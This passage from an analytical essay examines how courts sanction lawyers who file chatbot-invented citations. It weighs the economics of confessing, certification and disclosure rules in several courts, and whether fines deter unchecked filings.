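|---|---|---|---|
| *Green Building v. Peacock* | 2 invented cases | Admitted it in reply to the judge's order, offered refunds and a donation | No formal sanction |
| *Wadsworth v. Walmart* | 8 invented cases | Ignored the opponents' warning, then admitted it within four days of the judge's order | $3,000 and removal for the drafter, $1,000 each for two signers |
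| *Fletcher v. Experian* | 16 invented quotations, 5 other misstatements | Blamed public websites, admitted limited AI use when pressed | $2,500 |
| *LNU v. Blanche* | 2 invented cases and 2 invented quotations in the first brief, more elsewhere | Called them typing errors, denied AI use three times | $2,500 each, six-month suspension |
| *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky* | 15 invented cases, 8 invented quotations | Explained nothing | $15,500, fees, claims dismissed |

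Candour seems to matter most for whether a lawyer is formally sanctioned at all, and for penalties that threaten a career. It has much less effect on the size of a fine. A firm that makes amends may still pay the victims in full and protect only its reputation. ABA Journal's *BigLaw firm won't be sanctioned for hallucinated cases after paying attorney fees* reports that Gordon Rees, a large firm, voluntarily paid more than $55,000 in fees over a former lawyer's false citations in an Alabama bankruptcy case. The judge reprimanded the lawyer but imposed no further penalty on the firm.

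### How strong the pattern is

Feldman (2026), in *After the Hallucination*, reviewed 100 recent American cases from Charlotin's database. Nearly every case with a highly material error ended in a serious consequence. Misleading explanations, blame-shifting and fresh errors were associated with harsher results, while serious consequences were markedly less common when lawyers promptly admitted the error. Belanger (2025), in *You won't believe the excuses lawyers have after getting busted*, reviewed 23 sanctions cases and found that many judges recommended early admission as the simplest way to a lighter penalty.

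The correlation between admitting an error and receiving a lighter penalty probably overstates how much the admission helps. Admitting two bad citations is easier than admitting fifty, so lawyers who admit errors may also have made smaller ones. Judges also respond to factors that often accompany an admission, such as a clean record or personal hardship. In *Hall v. Academy Charter School*, the lawyer's firm told the court it was investigating the problem. She paid no fine, but ABA Journal's *Court rejects monetary sanctions for AI-generated fake cases* attributes this to tragedy in her personal life.

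Some judges decline to sanction a lawyer because they believe the lawyer's explanation. A magistrate judge in Illinois recommended a $5,000 sanction for Kathryn Curry, whose brief contained two cases invented by ChatGPT. Curry explained that she made the mistake while teaching her eighth-grade daughter about the dangers of AI. Law360's *Atty Avoids Sanctions After Adding AI Hallucinations To Brief* (2025) reports that the district judge rejected the recommendation because such odd circumstances "couldn't have been made up".

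Lawyers who stay silent about an error sometimes receive light penalties too. Mealey's *Judge Declines Sanctions After Lawyer Swears Off Future AI Use* (2026) describes a father and daughter in Connecticut who, much like Sethi, tried to correct a brief without saying why it needed correcting. They largely escaped sanctions after the father swore off AI and both enrolled in further training.

### The economics of confessing

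The Ninth Circuit judges told lawyers that there is "no upside" to denying AI use, since a false citation breaks the same rules whatever produced it. That is true for a lawyer the judges have already caught, but a lawyer whose fake citations nobody has noticed has an obvious reason to keep quiet. A policy meant to encourage admissions has to give that lawyer a stronger reason to come forward.

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, worked out how much to lower the penalty for people who report themselves. Their model covers any harmful act that an authority detects only some of the time. Without self-reporting, someone commits the act if the gain, *b*, is at least the expected penalty, *ps*, where *p* is the chance of detection and *s* is the penalty. If wrongdoers can report themselves and pay a smaller sum, *r*, for certain, they will report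 if *r* is no more than *ps*, and they will commit the act if *b* is at least the smaller of *r* and *ps*. Setting *r* equal to *ps* therefore gives everyone who commits the act a reason to report it, without making the act worthwhile for anyone who was deterred before.

If the penalty for filing invented cases is $10,000 and the chance of detection is 30%, the expected penalty is $3,000, so a lawyer who reports the error should pay $3,000. With or without this $7,000 discount, a lawyer who would save $2,000 worth of time by not reading the cases will read them, while one under a worse deadline who would save $4,000 will not. The discount therefore doesn't weaken deterrence, but it leads the second lawyer to confess after discovering the fakes.

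Kaplow and Shavell emphasise two benefits. The authority does not have to investigate people who confess, and wrongdoers who dislike risk avoid an uncertain penalty. Such people would pay somewhat more than $3,000 for certainty. The first benefit is modest in court, because judges and opponents have to read the citations in every brief anyway. A benefit mentioned in a footnote fits better, which is that early reporting can limit the damage. For example, a toxic spill is easier to clean up if the company reports it at once. An opponent who hears about a fake case the day after filing does not spend hours looking for it, and the judge does not rely on it.

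### Before anyone notices, and after

The discount for admitting an error should be smaller when the lawyer is less likely to escape punishment. Kaplow and Shavell argue that a suspect who confesses when the police have little evidence deserves a larger reduction than one who confesses after they have built most of a case. Applied to a $10,000 penalty, with invented but plausible chances of punishment for a lawyer who stays silent, their rule gives these amounts.

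| When the lawyer admits the error | Chance of punishment if silent | Charge that keeps deterrence the same | Discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before anyone notices | 30% | $3,000 | $7,000 |
| After the opponent notices | 80% | $8,000 | $2,000 |
| After an order to show cause | Nearly 100% | Nearly $10,000 | Almost nothing |

Most of the discounts that courts have given went to lawyers who admitted the error only after a judge ordered them to explain. Bernstein, Ayala and, in Virginia's *Iovino* case, Thad Guyer all confessed at that stage, and Bernstein and Guyer paid no fine. Guyer did volunteer some mistakes that the court and his opponents had both missed, and the judge credited him for it, according to Fox News. The judge still sent the hearing transcript to the bar authorities in Virginia and Oregon, according to *Federal Judge in Virginia Declines To Sanction Lawyer Who Filed AI-Generated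 Erroneous Citations*.

Results vary when a lawyer tries to correct an error after an opponent has noticed it. In Mealey's *Sanctions Imposed For Canceled Deposition But Not For Fake Case Citation* (2026), a California magistrate judge refused to sanction a lawyer over an apparently invented case because she had promptly corrected her brief. In *Support v. MPH International* (2025), the lawyer, Russo, had to report himself to the State Bar of California, and the judge awarded the opponent some of its fees. Russo had tried to withdraw the flawed motion, which by the opponent's count contained 12 to 14 citation errors. Law360's *Atty Fights Uphill To Nix Sanctions For Motion With AI Errors* reports his complaint that the other side wanted $40,000 to agree to the withdrawal. An opponent who has already found the fake citations has leverage over the lawyer, which is a good reason to admit the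 error sooner.

The earliest admissions, like corrections made during the safe harbour, may never reach Charlotin's list. *LNU* comes closest to showing how judges would treat an early admission, because nobody had publicly questioned the brief when Sethi filed his motion to correct. The judges said only that honesty at that point "may" have earned a lighter penalty. A lawyer who owns up on that basis gives up a fair chance of escaping a penalty in return for unspecified leniency.

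Judges' practice after an order to show cause is better justified as imposing a normal penalty for unread citations and a higher one for lying about them. Bernstein's leniency makes little sense as a reward for reporting, since the judge already knew. But a lawyer who lies at that stage commits a second offence, and Hersh's judges spent considerable effort searching websites for summaries that were not there. Kaplow and Shavell point to a parallel in hit-and-run laws, which make failing to report an accident a separate crime. The Ninth Circuit judges come close to this approach by treating disclosure as a duty, but they could make it plainer by stating the normal penalty first and then the increase for lying.

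### Whether a discount makes carelessness cheap

Critics of leniency worry that lawyers will skip the checking and apologise if something turns up. With the numbers above, they are right whenever the charge falls below $3,000. If a lawyer who confesses pays only $1,000, one who would save $2,000 by not reading the cases will stop reading them. Charging nothing is worse still, and Rule 11's safe harbour comes close to that. Hersh's history also supports the critics, since she avoided a fine in June 2025 and by the autumn had filed the brief with 16 invented quotations. The obvious fix is to limit the discount to first offences, as the *Jenkins* test does.

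A discount may instead be too small to bring anyone forward. Kaplow and Shavell thought this was common in practice. They also noted that some people do not know they have broken the law, which describes most lawyers who file a chatbot's fake citations. These lawyers have to find the errors before they can report them, so the discount must also make it worthwhile to check past filings.

Suppose a lawyer files a brief unread the night before a deadline, and there is a one in five chance that it contains an invented case. If she does nothing, her expected penalty is a fifth of $3,000, or $600. Checking the brief the next week would take $300 of her time, and she would have a one in five chance of finding an invented case and owing the penalty for admitting it. If that penalty is also $3,000, checking costs her $900 on average, so she leaves the brief alone. Checking late saves her money only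 if the penalty for admitting the error is below $1,500. At exactly $1,500, her expected cost is $600 whether or not she checks, so filing unread is no cheaper than it was before.

A judge can reduce a fine more easily than the harm from publicity. Bernstein's firm told the judge that newspapers had already named him and his client, and that he found this humiliating. Suppose that exposure hurts a lawyer as much as losing $20,000, and that the fine is another $10,000. With a 30% chance of detection, a lawyer who stays silent has an expected loss of $9,000. If confessing means certain exposure, a lawyer who confesses loses the equivalent of $20,000 even when the judge waives the whole fine. The Ninth Circuit judges require a lawyer to tell the court and the opponent, which can be done without involving the newspapers. A judge who wants early confessions could accept a short notice of correction,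 make the lawyer pay for any time the opponent has lost, and leave the lawyer's name out of any published order.

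## The case for certification and disclosure before filing

A lawyer can admit a false citation only after filing it, but many judges would rather have a statement when the brief arrives. Since 2023 some have required one through standing orders, which apply to every case before a judge, and in 2026 whole courts began adding similar requirements to their rules. Some of these rules require filers to disclose whether they used AI, and others require them to certify that somebody checked the citations. A court could also demand proof, such as a link to each decision or a copy of it.

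### Disclosure

Judge Nina Wang of the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado requires a statement about AI in every filing, including those written without it. Under her *NYW Standing Order Regarding AI Certification*, everyone who helped draft the filing must sign. If AI drafted any of the language, even language that a person later edited, they must also certify that a human reviewed it for accuracy and that every citation is to a real authority. Judge Broderick in Manhattan also requires both disclosure and a certificate, including from people without lawyers, according to Yeary (2026), who surveyed such orders for a blog on drug and device law. Law360's *Tracking Federal Judge Orders On Artificial Intelligence* reports that lawyers in the federal court for western North Carolina must certify with every brief that they did not use AI to help prepare it, which amounts to a ban.

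A judge can't tell from an ordinary signature how a lawyer wrote the brief. A disclosure gives the judge and the opponent a reason to look up the citations early, but it is only as reliable as the signer's knowledge. Sethi's firm banned AI, so he could have signed a denial of AI use in *LNU v. Blanche* without hesitation. Judge Wang's requirement that every drafter sign is a sensible answer, since it would have covered the unlicensed graduates who wrote the arguments in *LNU*.

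Disclosure also becomes less informative as AI use spreads. The Oklahoma Court of Criminal Appeals' *Order Adopting New Procedural Rule* defines generative AI as any AI that generates content in response to a user's prompt or query, which seems to include the summaries at the top of search results. If nearly every lawyer has to disclose AI use, the disclosure no longer helps anyone decide which briefs to check.

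A lawyer who used AI but denies it on a disclosure has knowingly misled the court, yet the risk of being caught is fairly low. A judge will usually have grounds for suspicion only if the brief contains fabricated material or a clue like the "CoCounsel" file name in *United States v. Farris*.

### Certificates

Certification makes it easier to catch a lawyer who lies about checking their citations. A lawyer who has only signed a filing under Rule 11 can still argue about what inquiry was reasonable or, in the Second Circuit, about what they sincerely believed. A lawyer who has also certified that they personally opened every cited case has much less to argue about. Nobody can open a case that does not exist, so a single invented case proves the certificate false, and the signer knew whether they had looked.

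David Schwartz avoided a sanction in *United States v. Cohen* because the judge found him careless but not dishonest. If he had signed a certificate saying he had looked up his three cases when he had not, he would have made a knowingly false statement, and the bad-faith standard would no longer have protected him.

The effect of certification depends on who has to do the checking. Judge Wang accepts review by "another human", so a lawyer in Schwartz's position, who believed that a respected colleague had found the cases, might sign honestly. Such a lawyer could not honestly sign the certificate that the Ninth Circuit judges imposed in *LNU*. For two years, every lawyer at Sethi's firm must state under penalty of perjury whether they used generative AI, name the tool, and certify that the signing lawyer has personally reviewed the filing and that all its citations and quotations refer to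 existing authority.

Even that certificate would not prevent the common error of citing a real case for a point it does not discuss. Sethi had cited *Singh v. Gonzales* for the point that minor translation errors are not grounds for disbelieving an asylum seeker, but *Singh* is about a late request to reopen a case. A lawyer could file the same citation again and truthfully certify that the authority exists.

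The certificate deters lawyers from skipping the work by raising the penalty for doing so. Suppose a lawyer can save $2,000 worth of time by not reading the cases, and has a 30% chance of being caught if one is fake. If the usual penalty for carelessness is $3,000, the expected penalty is $900, and she files without reading them. If a false certificate raises the penalty to $10,000, the expected penalty is $3,000, and she reads them. These amounts are invented, and the calculation assumes that she knows there is a fake. The certificate can also discourage candour. A lawyer who later finds the fake must now confess to a false certificate as well, and if the judge would impose the full $10,000 penalty for that, she is better off staying silent.

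Certification and disclosure requirements do not work on someone who signs without reading. In *Mata*, Peter LoDuca swore to an affidavit without checking it, and a line of standard text at the end of a brief is easier to ignore than an oath.

### Links and copies

A lawyer who has to attach the decisions, or link to them, must at least find them. Rule 32.1 of the Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure already requires a party who cites a federal decision that is not in a publicly accessible electronic database to file a copy with the brief. Extending that requirement to every citation would make lying much more work, since the lawyer would have to forge a judgment. Lawyers have filed forgeries, though perhaps unwittingly. When Judge Castel ordered copies in *Mata*, he received excerpts written by a chatbot, but they were so strange that they helped to expose the fraud.

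Links take less work to provide than copies but are easier to get wrong, because a fake citation can use the volume and page number of a real case. Elrod notes that the citation given for *Varghese*, the best known of the fake cases in *Mata*, leads to a different decision. The UNC Law Library found that Westlaw and Lexis have both occasionally linked a fake case to the real one with the same volume and page number. A link therefore helps only if someone compares the case names, though software can do some of this.

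Proof of this kind also does little to reveal misrepresentations unless the filer marks the passage relied on. And it is most burdensome for people without lawyers, who may have to find and print everything without a commercial database. Perhaps for these reasons, none of the new appellate and statewide rules described below requires it.

### The Fifth Circuit's abandoned rule

After *Mata*, the Fifth Circuit appointed three judges to study the problem. In 2024 it considered a rule that combined disclosure with certification. Lawyers and self-represented litigants would have had to certify either that they had used no generative AI to prepare a document or that a human had checked the AI-generated text for accuracy.

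Thirteen judges, professors and practitioners sent comments. Many thought the rule unnecessary because Rule 11 and the appeals courts' Rule 46 already require accurate filings. The three judges recommended dropping it, and the court agreed, concluding that the existing rules were enough to deter misuse of AI. It posted a reminder on its website that lawyers must review their filings. Several law scholars told Law360 they hoped other courts would follow its example.

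Two years later, in *Fletcher v. Experian*, Chief Judge Elrod wrote that the problem was "getting worse—not better". She listed eleven decisions from trial courts in the circuit, all from November 2024 or later, in which lawyers had filed hallucinations. The list does not show that the rule would have prevented any of these filings, since trial courts elsewhere found fakes despite standing orders. But the rule might have spared the judges in *Fletcher* some of the hard work of establishing that Heather Hersh had used AI and verified nothing. Under the 2024 proposal, she would have had to choose one of two statements on the day she filed. Her later admission that she had used AI would have ruled out the first, and her invented quotations would have been strong evidence against the second.

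### The Ninth Circuit's note

The Ninth Circuit also decided against a separate certificate. In December 2025 its advisory committee added a note to Rule 32-1 explaining that the signature itself is "an attestation that the signer has reviewed the filing" and is responsible for its accuracy, however the signer prepared it. The judges in *LNU* interpreted this as a duty to read every cited authority.

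The note gives judges some of the benefit of a certificate without creating a form or a duty to disclose, and it helped them reject Sethi's plea that he had not known about the AI. The weakness is that Sethi had probably never thought of his signature as a certificate. Few lawyers read advisory committee notes, and people representing themselves hardly ever do. The judges who took this approach also required an explicit certificate from Sethi's firm, so they seem to regard disclosure as a remedy for people who have already misled a court.

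### The rules of 2026

Unlike the Fifth Circuit, the Tenth adopted a certification rule in November 2026, becoming the first federal appeals court to do so. Henderson reports that lawyers and self-represented parties must certify that a human verified all cited authorities and quotations. From the start of 2027, judges may punish violations by imposing monetary sanctions, awarding fees, striking the document, treating the affected issue as waived, or dismissing the appeal. The court's clerk, Chris Wolpert, told Reuters that lawyers already had to check their filings but that the court kept seeing cases where they had not (quoted in InternetUA, *У США юристів можуть зобов’язати перевіряти всі судові документи*, 2026).

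Waiver is a troubling penalty because it penalizes the client for the lawyer's mistake. If a lawyer fails to check a citation, the judges can refuse to consider the argument it supports. Oklahoma's highest criminal court also allows waiver, so a prisoner could lose a ground of appeal because their lawyer didn't check a citation from a chatbot.

Florida's rule covers AI-generated errors, though its text does not mention AI. Under the Supreme Court of Florida's *In re* (2026), anyone who signs a court filing after 15 June 2026, whether a lawyer or an unrepresented person, represents that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". After notice and a hearing, a judge may impose anything from a reprimand to contempt or dismissal. An older clause in the same rule, about having good grounds for the document, is qualified by the words "to the best of the signer's knowledge",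 but the new clause has no such qualifier. Read literally, it is a form of strict responsibility, because a careful lawyer misled by a reliable database would still have made an untrue representation. Sanctions are discretionary, however, so a judge can excuse such a lawyer.

Texas proposed a similar change on 26 June. Under the Supreme Court of Texas' *Preliminary Approval of Amendments to Texas Rule of Civil Procedure 13* (2026), the signer of a filing represents having "verified its accuracy, including that the legal citations, quotations, and holdings are not fabricated". The version for appeals adds citations to the record. According to a comment, the rule is not meant for disputes about how to interpret real cases. Judges would have to presume good faith and keep sanctions proportionate. Before striking a filing or dismissing a case, they would have to either try lesser penalties or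 explain why those would not be enough. The court expected the rule to take effect on 1 October, but its list of rule orders, *Rules Advisories*, showed no final approval by 4 September, and Demir still described the rule as a proposal in October.

California's proposal concerns bar discipline. In August 2025 the California Supreme Court asked the State Bar to consider adding its AI guidance to the conduct rules. An early draft, quoted in LawNext's *California Bar Proposes Rule Requiring Lawyers to Verify Every AI Output* (2026), would have required lawyers to "independently review, verify, and exercise professional judgment" over any AI output used for a client. After public comment, the drafters narrowed the draft to require that lawyers exercise professional judgment about how they use technology and verify the authorities they cite.

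The State Bar of California's *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) left another draft comment unchanged. Under that comment, the duty of candour includes making sure that no cited authority is "fabricated, misstated, or taken out of context". The second round of public comment closed on 6 August, and the State Bar had not adopted the amendments by October.

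*California's Proposed Ethics Rules Emphasize Duty to Avoid AI Hallucinations*, a post on the legal blog Indisputably, argues that the comments create no new duties. That may understate the change to the duty of candour, which lawyers can currently breach only knowingly. If candour includes checking, a regulator could treat an unread citation as a failure of honesty as well as competence.

| Rule | What the filer must do or state | Only if AI was used? | Status |
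|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth Circuit proposal | State that no AI was used, or that a human checked its text | No, everyone signs one or the other | Dropped |
| Ninth Circuit note | Nothing beyond signing | No | In place since December 2025 |
| Tenth Circuit rule | Certify that a human verified authorities and quotations | Yes | Takes effect at the start of 2027 |
| Florida Rule 2.515 | Represent that authorities exist and are accurately cited | No | In force since 15 June 2026 |
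| Texas Rule 13 | Represent that the signer verified accuracy | No | Still a proposal in October 2026 |
| California comment on candour | Verify authorities before filing | No | Not adopted by October 2026 |

### Whether the new rules are redundant

The commenters who persuaded the Fifth Circuit were right that lawyers already have a duty to check. Wolpert answered that many still don't check. A certificate brings the duty to filers' attention when they file, which matters most for people without lawyers, who have probably never heard of Rule 11.

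The older rules also have gaps that a certificate can fill. Rule 11 does not cover discovery motions, while Judge Wang's order covers every filing. The gap is wider in Texas, where the existing Rule 13 penalises a baseless filing only if the signer also acted in bad faith or meant to harass someone. A Texas lawyer who carelessly cites an invented case may therefore not have broken it. The amendment would let judges sanction that lawyer.

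### A patchwork of orders

Separate orders by individual judges create extra work for lawyers. A lawyer may need a signed statement from every drafter in one court and a promise not to use AI at all in another, and could break either rule with a brief that contains no errors. Judge Fuentes, a federal magistrate judge in Illinois, withdrew his order because he found it no longer necessary and slightly burdensome, according to Law360's tracker. Local rules also change. Snell & Wilmer's *The Eastern District of Texas Announces Planned Amendment to AI-Related Local Rule* describes a federal court's plan to extend its rule to all litigants, after it had covered only those without lawyers.

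Florida's chief justice called the local orders in his state reasonable but a "patchwork", and barred the lower courts from requiring their own disclosures or certificates about AI. Judges there may still warn people about sanctions. The Eighteenth Judicial Circuit's *Admin Order 26-24* (2026) rescinded a local AI order within four days. A single statewide rule removes most of the inconsistency for lawyers who practise only in that state. Those who work across state lines still face different rules. Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings* reports, for example, that Connecticut's new rule covers AI-produced evidence as well as citations.

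### Stigma

Using AI to draft a brief is lawful in most courts, but a disclosure rule singles out the lawyers who admit it. A judge may read their work more sceptically, and Oregon's appeal judges have already expressed a low opinion of AI-drafted briefs. In experiments, people also tend to trust someone less after learning that they used AI. Lawyers who hide their AI use avoid this scepticism unless something goes wrong, so the rule penalises honesty.

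A certificate that everyone signs, whether or not they used AI, avoids this problem. It also covers false quotations that a person typed from memory. Florida and Texas both chose this approach, and the Texas comment says verification matters "regardless of whether artificial intelligence was used". A universal certificate gives up the early warning that disclosure might provide, but that warning has little value if the lawyers most likely to file fake citations are also the least likely to know or admit where their citations came from.

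### Whether lawyers comply

Nobody seems to have published figures on how often lawyers obey disclosure orders. Law360's tracker records the orders but not whether lawyers complied. Failures to disclose come to light when a citation goes wrong, as in *Flowz Digital v. Dalal*, where the judge asked why the lawyer had ignored a standing order to disclose AI use. Lawyers who ignored such an order but filed accurate briefs would go unnoticed.

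Judge Wang's order could provide a rough measure of how truthfully lawyers disclose AI use, because every filing before her has to state whether the drafters used AI. A researcher could compare the share of filings that disclose it with surveys of how many lawyers use generative AI at work. The two figures would not match exactly, since a lawyer may use AI for emails but never for briefs. But if only one filing in fifty disclosed any AI use, some lawyers would probably be answering falsely.

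## Do sanctions make lawyers check?

A lawyer who signs a false certificate is betting that nobody will look up the citations, and so is one who files an unread brief in a court that requires no certificate. The calculation Kaplow and Shavell applied to confessions also gives a rough idea of how large a sanction must be before a lawyer is better off checking.

### The price of an unread brief

Suppose a lawyer who cares only about money has drafted a brief with a chatbot and is deciding whether to read the cases it cites. Reading them would take time worth *C* to her. If she files without reading them, there is a chance *h* that the draft contains a false citation, a chance *p* that someone notices it, and a loss *S* if they do. Her expected penalty is *h* × *p* × *S*, and she checks only if this is more than *C*.

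As an illustration, checking a brief with 20 citations at 10 minutes each takes a lawyer 200 minutes, which costs $1,000 if her time is worth $300 an hour. If one draft in five contains a false citation, someone notices half of those errors, and the loss is $3,000, the median in Vaquill's count, her expected penalty for not checking is 0.2 × 0.5 × $3,000, or $300. She therefore saves $700 by not checking, and checking would save her money only if the loss exceeded $10,000. Under Oregon's schedule, a single invented case costs $500, which would make her expected penalty $50.

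Better detection alone would not persuade her to check. Even if someone noticed every false citation, a $3,000 loss would give an expected penalty of only $600. The table shows how large the loss must be to make a $1,000 check worthwhile.

| Chance that someone notices | Loss needed if 1 draft in 5 has an error | Loss needed if 1 draft in 20 has an error |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | $5,000 | $20,000 |
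| 1 in 2 | $10,000 | $40,000 |
| 1 in 4 | $20,000 | $80,000 |
| 1 in 10 | $50,000 | $200,000 |

As chatbots improve, fewer false citations reach the court, but each lawyer has less reason to look for the ones that remain, so it takes a larger loss to make lawyers check. Filing without checking may sometimes be reasonable. If one draft in 20 has a false citation, spending $1,000 to check each draft is worthwhile for everyone concerned only if a false citation does at least $20,000 of harm. Eaton's brief did that much harm, but two invented cases that an opponent spots in an afternoon usually do not.

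Lawyers can also do a partial check. Looking up whether a case exists might take one minute instead of ten, so checking 20 citations would cost $100. If half of the errors in the lawyer's drafts are invented cases, this check is worth doing because it cuts her expected penalty by $150. Reading the cases to catch the other half would cost another $900 and cut the penalty by only another $150, so she would stop filing invented cases but keep misdescribing real ones. Elrod described a similar shift in *Fletcher v. Experian*, writing that the problem now often appears as false quotations or statements of law attributed to real decisions. Better models could have caused the same shift without sanctions.

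The arithmetic assumes that the lawyer can roughly estimate *h*. Steven Schwartz, in *Mata*, thought it was about zero, so no fine could have made him check. Publicity helps people like him by teaching them that the risk exists. That effect was probably strongest in 2023 and must be weaker now that most lawyers have heard the warning.

### Losses beyond the fine

The fine is often a small part of what a lawyer loses. In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), the judge found that Rudy Renfer, then a federal prosecutor, had used generative AI to draft a brief and filed it with fabricated quotations and misstated holdings. The judge thought that his misconduct, lack of candour and position of trust would ordinarily justify serious sanctions. But Renfer had already suffered professional consequences, so the judge imposed only a public reprimand, with no fine.

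Losses like his add to the cost of a fine. If a lawyer fined $3,000 also loses a client worth $7,000, her total loss reaches $10,000, the point at which she would rather check. But the lost client affects her decision only if she expects the loss, and it happens only if the client finds out and minds.

Financial sanctions matter less to a large firm. The Volokh Conspiracy's *One of the 100 Biggest American Law Firms Pays >$50K* (2025) notes that the firm that paid its opponents' fees in an Alabama bankruptcy case had more than 1,600 lawyers. The payment was about $55,000, or roughly $34 per lawyer, whereas the full sum would be a burden on a solo lawyer for years.

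Insurance can also reduce the lawyer's loss. Malpractice policies commonly exclude fines and court sanctions but cover claims by clients, so if a client loses a case over fake citations and makes a claim against the lawyer, an insurer may pay much of it. The insurer then has a reason to require checking, or to charge more to lawyers who do not check.

Raising a fine above what a lawyer can pay does not deter her any further. If a court could collect only $4,000 from her, a $50,000 sanction would deter her no more than a $4,000 one, and her expected penalty in the example would never exceed $400. The same is true of self-represented litigants who cannot afford the filing fee. Courts can still strike their papers or stop them from filing more, and they can take away a lawyer's right to practise.

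### Strict responsibility and fault in the same arithmetic

In *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, a 1980 paper about accidents, Steven Shavell showed that both rules can lead people to take the right amount of care, and that the main difference is how often people do the risky activity under each.

A quick look always exposes an invented case, so a loss of $10,000 is enough to make a lawyer check under either rule. The rules differ for misrepresentations, because careful readers still make mistakes. Suppose a lawyer who reads every case still has a one in 20 chance of misdescribing one. Under a negligence rule, careful reading ends her liability, so a loss of $10,000 is still enough to make her read. Under strict responsibility, she remains liable for the errors she misses. Reading cuts her risk from one in five to one in 20, a reduction of only three quarters, so the loss must reach about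 $13,300 to make her read. Between those two figures, the negligence rule produces more checking than strict responsibility, the reverse of what defenders of strict responsibility usually expect. Above $13,300, she reads under both rules.

The two rules then differ in the other way Shavell describes, in whether the lawyer uses AI at all. With a loss of $20,000, a careful lawyer under strict responsibility still expects to pay 0.05 × 0.5 × $20,000, or $500, on each brief she drafts with AI. If the chatbot saves her $400 of drafting, and her briefs would have no such errors without it, she will give it up. Under negligence she will keep using it. If an error does $5,000 of harm, the errors that slip through cost other people $250 a brief, which is less than the chatbot saves, so strict responsibility has made her give up a tool worth using. If an error does $10,000 of harm, they cost other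 people $500 a brief, and negligence has let her save $400 at their expense.

A bad-faith rule is weaker than either. If a judge would find bad faith in one careless lawyer out of four, the loss needed to make checking worthwhile rises from $10,000 to $40,000. A trusting lawyer is safer not checking, as in *Cohen*, so larger fines give her very little reason to check.

### What judges infer from the number of cases

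Many judges have concluded that the sanctions so far are too small. Rodriguez agrees and collects several examples. In the Indiana case *Mid Central Operating Engineers v. HoosierVac*, a lawyer had filed nonexistent citations three times, and the judge observed that penalties on other lawyers "have evidently failed to act as a deterrent". In *Parker v. Costco*, a judge in Washington state wrote of a "tidal wave" of misconduct and thought financial sanctions had not deterred lawyers enough.

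The number of cases has grown. When Elrod wrote in February 2026, Charlotin listed 239 American cases involving lawyers, and by mid-October he listed 587. But the number can rise even if sanctions are working. Suppose lawyers file 10,000 AI-drafted briefs one year and 40,000 the next, and courts find false citations in 100 and then in 200. The number of cases doubles, but the share of briefs in which courts find false citations falls from 1% to 0.5%. Lawyers' use of AI has grown quickly, and judges and opponents have learned to look for fakes. Either change would add cases whatever effect sanctions had.

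The cause of the slower pace of new cases during 2026 is also unclear. Charlotin credits better tools, but judges were imposing heavier penalties in the same months.

Some people doubt that there is much to explain. *Reasonable or Overreach?* (Artigliere and Hamilton, 2025) notes that American courts receive millions of filings a year and quotes Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas who thinks many of his colleagues have overreacted. He sees missing a chatbot's mistake as not wholly different from missing a first-year lawyer's.

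Nobody seems to have published a fair test of whether sanctions make lawyers check. Such a test would count all false citations, including those nobody had noticed. A researcher could use software to look up every citation in a sample of briefs from one district, before and after its judges began imposing harsher sanctions, and do the same in neighbouring districts where sanctions had not changed.

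### Lawyers who do it again

Repeat offenders offer a more direct test, since they show how the same person behaves before and after a court intervenes. Pfefferkorn found only five lawyers who appeared more than once in her 114 cases. That low number may overstate the effect of sanctions, because a second offence is counted only if someone notices it, and many lawyers in her sample had only a few months to commit one.

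Some lawyers keep relying on unchecked AI output even while a court is scrutinizing their work. Perez (2025) reported in *NY State Court Sanctions Atty For Doubling Down On AI* that a lawyer in a New York state court had defended his inaccurate and invented cases with more AI-invented material. *Beyond the Mirage*, a New York State Bar Association article, describes another New York lawyer, in *LeTennier*, who kept using flawed research methods and did not check the results. The judges in that case imposed $5,000 for the fake cases, plus $2,500 each on the lawyer and the client for a frivolous appeal.

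Most of the known repeat filings came after a warning but before any penalty, including those by James Martin Paul in the *ByoPlanet* cases, Kathleen Wilson in *Withers* and Heather Hersh in *Fletcher*. These cases are good evidence that embarrassment and warnings fail with some lawyers, but much weaker evidence about fines, because none of the three had yet paid one for false citations.

Repeat offenders also don't seem to be weighing the effort of checking against the risk of a sanction. Once a judge has questioned a lawyer's citations, someone will almost certainly look up the next batch, and checking is plainly less trouble than being sanctioned. Lawyers who still don't check are probably overwhelmed, trust the tool, or no longer know how to do the research. A larger fine may not change their behavior, but a suspension would at least stop the filings.

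### Johnson v. Dunn

In July 2025, in *Johnson v. Dunn*, a judge of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama set out to impose a sanction that would act as a deterrent. Two routine motions in the case contained five false citations. Matthew Reeves, a partner at the law firm Butler Snow who was defending a former head of Alabama's prisons, had asked ChatGPT for cases supporting two points while revising the motions, and did not look up the cases it gave him. Since June 2023 his firm had required written permission for such use and a full check of the results, and Reeves knew of these limits and ignored them.

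William Cranford, who had written the first drafts, corrected the grammar in Reeves's additions, then signed and filed both motions. He did not usually check citations that his supervisors added. The third lawyer, William Lunsford, who led their practice group, skimmed one of the motions and did not check its citations. The day after the prisoner's lawyers reported the fakes, Judge Manasco ordered an explanation, and the lawyers admitted everything within three days.

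The judge called the usual reprimands and modest fines "insufficient deterrents" and wanted a sanction that would make this use of AI "unprofitable". Yellowhammer News' *Federal judge issues scathing order against three Alabama attorneys* reports her reasoning that if fines and embarrassment worked, there would not be so many cases to cite. She also saw that the lawyers' main client, the state attorney general's office, would not punish them, since it had told her that Lunsford was still its "counsel of choice".

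So instead of imposing a fine, she publicly reprimanded the three lawyers, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar. Law360's *Courts 'Turning Up The Heat' On AI Fake Citation Sanctions* reports that they also had to send her order to clients, opposing lawyers and judges in every pending case where they appeared. She could have suspended them too, but chose not to because of an independent investigation the firm had commissioned. She did not sanction the firm itself.

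Unlike a fixed fine, this kind of publicity grows with the size of the lawyer's practice. A lawyer with 50 open cases has to tell the people involved in all 50. The court also has nothing to collect, and the publicity still affects lawyers whose firms would pay a fine for them.

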